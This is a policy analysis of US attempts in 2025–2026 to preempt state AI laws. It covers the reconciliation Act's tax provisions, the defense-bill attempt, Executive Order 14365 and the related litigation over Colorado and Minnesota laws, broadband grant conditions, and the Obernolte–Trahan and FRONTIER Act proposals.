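Section 70301 lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment, including servers and AI chips, in the year the equipment is first used. Under the previous law, the share that companies could deduct immediately was shrinking each year. A profitable company that puts $1 billion of servers into use in 2026 could have deducted about $360 million in the first year under the old rules, cutting its federal tax bill by about $76 million at the 21 percent corporate rate. It can now deduct the whole $1 billion that year and save $210 million. The total deduction is the same either way, so the company benefits by getting about $134 million of its tax savings several years sooner.

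Section 70302 makes a similar change for research. Since 2022, companies had been deducting the cost of domestic research over five years. They can now deduct it immediately, and the section explicitly counts software development as research, which includes much of the work AI companies pay engineers to do. The cost of research abroad must still be spread over 15 years. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the cost of tax bills for Congress, expects the change to add more than $141 billion to the deficit over ten years, according to APS News (2025). That is over 80 times the AI spending in the table, but the change applies to research in every industry.

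Chipmakers get two further benefits. Section 70307 lets manufacturers deduct the full cost of new factory buildings if construction begins before 2029, and section 70308 raises the tax credit for investing in chip factories from 25 to 35 percent. A data center would generally not qualify for the factory deduction because it does not make a physical product. Its owner can deduct the servers immediately but must write off most of the building over decades.

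Some evidence suggests that the savings are large. Meta told investors in October 2025 that the Act would significantly reduce its federal tax payments for the rest of that year and beyond. It is much less clear whether the savings led to more data centers. In April, before either chamber had voted on the bill, Meta was already planning to invest between $64 billion and $72 billion in 2025. The building boom was already under way when the Act lowered its cost for companies like Meta.

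### What the Act means for state AI laws

The Act leaves state AI laws as they were. If a state sues a company under one of them, the company cannot argue that the Act expressly overrides the law, because Congress removed the clause that would have done so. The company could still argue for implied preemption, but that would be difficult because the Act's AI provisions mostly pay for federal projects and do not set standards for private AI developers that a state law could contradict.

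The Act does not endorse state AI laws either. Courts are wary of drawing conclusions from proposals that Congress did not enact, so a state may gain little by citing the Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), the Supreme Court gave such a proposal little weight because Congress can fail to pass something for many reasons. Senators also had different reasons for removing the moratorium, since even Cruz voted to remove it.

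State AI laws therefore face the same legal risks as before. A company could argue that a law forcing it to publish safety information violates the First Amendment, or that a law burdens interstate commerce too heavily. Congress could also still pass the same moratorium in another bill.

Three large states now have AI laws that the House text would probably have made unenforceable. Like Colorado's AI Act, each law regulates AI specifically and relies on civil penalties, so the exemptions would have done little to protect them.

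- **Texas:** Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) on June 22, 2025, while the Senate was still debating the ban. Since January 1, 2026, it has prohibited people from developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, among other things.
- **California:** Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on the same day as the Texas law. Large developers of the most powerful AI models must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state.
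- **New York:** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It places similar duties on large developers, gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

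## July 2025 to December 2026: the defense bill, the executive order and new bills

Three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House revived part of the idea in *America's AI Action Plan*, published on July 23, 2025. The plan advised against sending AI-related federal money to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds". Agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary grants, whose recipients they choose, and limit funding if those rules might make the money less effective. The plan did not name any state laws or set a deadline, so an agency could follow it without refusing a grant.

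### The attempt through the defense bill

In November, Republican leaders tried again to pass the ban, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year. Few members like to vote against the NDAA, so a provision that would struggle alone has a better chance of passing as part of it. The Byrd rule does not apply to the NDAA, so Republicans did not have to present the ban as a budget measure. But the bill was subject to the Senate's usual 60-vote threshold. Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed at least seven Democrats even if every Republican agreed.

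Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said in mid-November that leaders were considering the idea. Trump endorsed it on November 18, writing on social media that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were already circulating draft language by then.

Some Republicans opposed the plan, for much the same reasons as in the summer. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called it a subsidy to big technology companies. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who had led the Republican governors' letter in June, asked her party to drop it, and Hawley opposed it again in the Senate.

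On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the best place for preemption and said leaders would look elsewhere. The final text, released on December 7, left preemption out, and Trump signed the bill on December 18. This second defeat came without a roll call like the 99 to 1 vote in July, so it is harder to tell how many members would have supported preemption.

### What Executive Order 14365 directs

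Trump had already signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official text in the Federal Register, criticizes "50 discordant" state standards and singles out Colorado's AI Act, which it claims may force models to produce false results. The order set deadlines for five of its instructions.

| Instruction | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
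|---|---|---|
| The attorney general sets up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Set up on January 9 |
| The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished in late June, with no sign of it since |
| Commerce makes states on the list ineligible for BEAD money not needed for building networks | March 11, 2026 | No sign of the conditions |
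| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Proposed on July 1 |
| The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list |

The Commerce list matters most because other parts of the order depend on it. At a minimum, it must include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are obvious candidates because both require developers to disclose safety information. The department must also use the list to refer laws to the task force, but the task force can sue over any state AI law that the attorney general considers unlawful without waiting for the list.

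The order also directed every agency to review its discretionary grants and decide whether it could refuse money to states that pass conflicting AI laws. For states that already have such laws, agencies were to consider requiring a binding agreement not to enforce them during the grant. Such an agreement would work much like Cruz's broadband condition, but the state's obligation would come from a grant contract instead of a new statute.

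The last instruction was for two White House advisers to draft a proposal for Congress. They could not propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions limit only the proposal, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law.

The White House published the proposal on March 20, 2026. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) described it as a four-page list of priorities and reported that the three documents due on March 11 were more than a month late. Meanwhile, White House staff had been calling legislators in Republican states about bills they disliked. Those calls needed no new legal authority and may have had more immediate effect than the unpublished list.

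There is weak evidence that federal pressure had a wider effect, discouraging some states from enacting AI laws. According to Tech Policy Press (2026), 29 states had enacted AI laws by the middle of 2026, compared with 39 by the middle of 2025. But Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which could account for up to four states of the ten-state drop.

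### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It does not override state law under the Supremacy Clause, which covers only the Constitution, treaties and federal statutes. An agency can override state law only with powers that Congress has given it. This order also provides that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If California sued a developer under SB 53, the developer could not use the order as a defense.

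The same limit applies to the Commerce list. The law firm Baker Botts advised companies to keep complying with state laws even after Commerce lists them, because only a court can block a state law and a case could take months or years. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

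The administration therefore needs a separate legal argument for each law it challenges. The order suggests several, and the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the task force may use any other ground.

**Interstate commerce.** Courts read the Constitution to forbid states from favoring local businesses or burdening interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so one state's rules can affect its whole business. The states' best precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California keep a ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. SB 53 looks easier to defend than the pork ban, since many of the companies it covers are based in California.

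**Existing federal law.** Congress has passed few AI laws that a state law could contradict, so the order relies on the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Suppose a tool accurately predicts which borrowers will default, but its scores lead a bank to refuse applicants from one ethnic group more often. The administration's theory is that a developer that adjusts the scores to comply with Colorado's law makes them less truthful and so deceives the bank. Colorado's law would then conflict with the FTC Act.

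The argument is clever but weak, because Colorado's act required reasonable care against discrimination, not false predictions, and a developer that tells the bank how it adjusted the scores has not deceived anyone. But the FTC adopted the argument in the statement it proposed on July 1, 2026, under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC answered that the FTC has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Even a final policy statement would only set out the agency's view, which a court could reject.

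**Grant conditions.** Congress can attach conditions to the money it gives states, but an agency can add only those the law allows. The order reflects this limit by making states ineligible for funds only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It also requires Commerce to explain how conflicting AI laws threaten broadband networks, presumably because the Supreme Court requires grant conditions to relate to the grant's purpose.

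Opponents reply that in July 2025 Congress considered a section tying BEAD money to state AI laws and removed it. They can cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. The Supreme Court's reluctance to read much into rejected proposals weakens this argument, but it is still a good one against the BEAD condition. If Commerce already had the power to impose that condition, Cruz would have had little need for a new section. The removal is much less useful to a state defending its law against a constitutional claim, because a law that violates the Constitution is invalid whatever Congress thought of preemption.

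### Colorado and Minnesota in court

Colorado's AI Act, which the state had postponed to June 30, 2026, became the first real test. On April 9, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. Two weeks later, the Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Neither argument depended on interstate commerce or the FTC Act.

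On the day the department joined the lawsuit, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to pause enforcement. Under the terms described in Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Weiser would not enforce the act against xAI until the court decided the company's request for an injunction, which xAI would make after the state finished writing its rules.

The court never decided the underlying dispute, because on May 14 Governor Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. According to EPIC, the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". In a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom counted the case as the task force's first win and noted that the court had blocked enforcement three days after the pause. It was a win in practice, since the act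 is gone, but the administration did not get a ruling that it could use against other states. The lawsuit was also not the only reason for the act's replacement. Colorado had postponed the act before the executive order, and Polis had been uneasy about it even longer.

The repeal also left the FTC arguing against a law that no longer existed. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the FTC's July proposal used Colorado's act as its main example.

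In August, the Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A federal judge was then considering whether to block the ban. The filing matters because supporters of preemption have repeatedly promised to leave protections against this sort of abuse alone. The White House could say that its promise covered only child safety and applied only to its proposal to Congress, but that will not reassure people like Blackburn who rejected the 2025 compromise because its exemptions looked weak.

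Each case was also started by a company, and Jung expects the department to find it harder to bring cases on its own. Each suit can challenge only one law, so litigation is a slow substitute for the ban, which would have covered hundreds of laws at once.

### The $21 billion in broadband money

The order's BEAD condition covers far more money than Cruz's last version did. States had about $21 billion left after their first plans for building networks, roughly half of the program's money, compared with $500 million in the Senate's AI section. Arielle Roth, who runs the Commerce agency in charge of BEAD, credited the savings to a policy change that favored cheaper technologies over fiber-optic cable. States hoped to spend the remaining money on things like digital skills and cheaper internet service.

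The states are still waiting. In March, Roth postponed guidance on how states could use the money and which of them might be ineligible, saying she needed more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In June she told Congress the guidance would come in the summer. On September 3 her agency invited states to apply for grants to build more networks, but left other uses to "subsequent guidance", Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported.

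By late September, senators from both parties were demanding answers about the broadband funds, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). One of them was Susan Collins, who had cosponsored the amendment to remove the Senate's AI section. Commerce cannot single out states with onerous AI laws until it has a list of those laws, so states with no AI laws have also been waiting for guidance.

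California is the most informative case because it has enacted more AI regulations than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). It accepted its BEAD money in November 2026. The state disputed some federal conditions, but these concerned its rules on net neutrality and on phone companies' duty to serve everyone, according to Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*. Accepting the money does not settle what will happen to California's share of the leftover money, the only BEAD money the order threatens.

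### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

With the agencies behind schedule, attention returned to Congress. Blackburn had already released a draft bill in March that would override conflicting state laws while creating federal ones, the approach she had called for in 2025. On June 4, 2026, Obernolte, the California Republican behind the original House ban, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which got further than the other proposals.

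| | House ban, May 2025 | Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years | Three years |
| State laws blocked | Most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Laws "specifically targeting" the development of AI models |
| State laws on using or selling AI | Mostly blocked | Kept |
| Generally applicable laws | Exempt, but only if courts read the text generously | Kept |
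| New federal duties for developers | None | Large developers must address and disclose "catastrophic" risks |

The draft and the 2025 House ban would have affected different laws. If a Colorado bank used AI to score loan applicants, the House ban would have stopped the state from requiring the bank to assess the tool or explain a refusal. Under the draft, Colorado could have kept those rules because they concern the use of AI, though it might have lost its rules on how the tool's developer documents training data. The draft would have been much more likely to block SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since both regulate companies that develop the most powerful models. But similar federal duties would have replaced them, which answers the main objection to the House ban.

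A House Democratic commission on AI replied that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Anthropic wanted courts to interpret any preemption narrowly and leave doubtful cases to the states. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

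After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, with two more members from each party. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce, according to Capitol Releases, a site that republishes congressional statements. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The bill would keep state rules for companies that use AI, along with protections for minors.

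A court could read the word "new" as exempting SB 53, which was already in force, or as covering any duty that the federal law does not impose. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Lori Trahan's office, the sponsors promised a single national standard, which suggests the second reading.

### After the midterm elections

Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act when Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it expires and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

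Trahan has already changed her position on preemption. On November 19 she published a summary that called for "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. If the federal law gave developers a week to report a serious incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California's usual 15 days would be too long. Deadlines are easy to compare, but it would be much harder to decide whether a state law with stricter audits but weaker disclosure is more protective overall. Broadband Breakfast lists who would decide as an open issue.

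A floor would also deny companies much of what they wanted from preemption, since they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. Obernolte may not accept a floor, and Trump, who could veto the bill, has asked for one standard.

After the election, Republicans will control neither chamber from January, so they will no longer be able to pass preemption on their own through reconciliation, as they tried to in 2025. Even a reconciliation bill has to pass both chambers. They could still try to add preemption to the defense bill for fiscal 2027, which was pending in early December 2026. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast identified the main attempts at preemption as the executive order, the White House proposal and the FTC statement, not the defense bill. The administration can continue with the order under a Democratic Congress, but it will need Democratic votes in both chambers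 to override state AI laws by statute.
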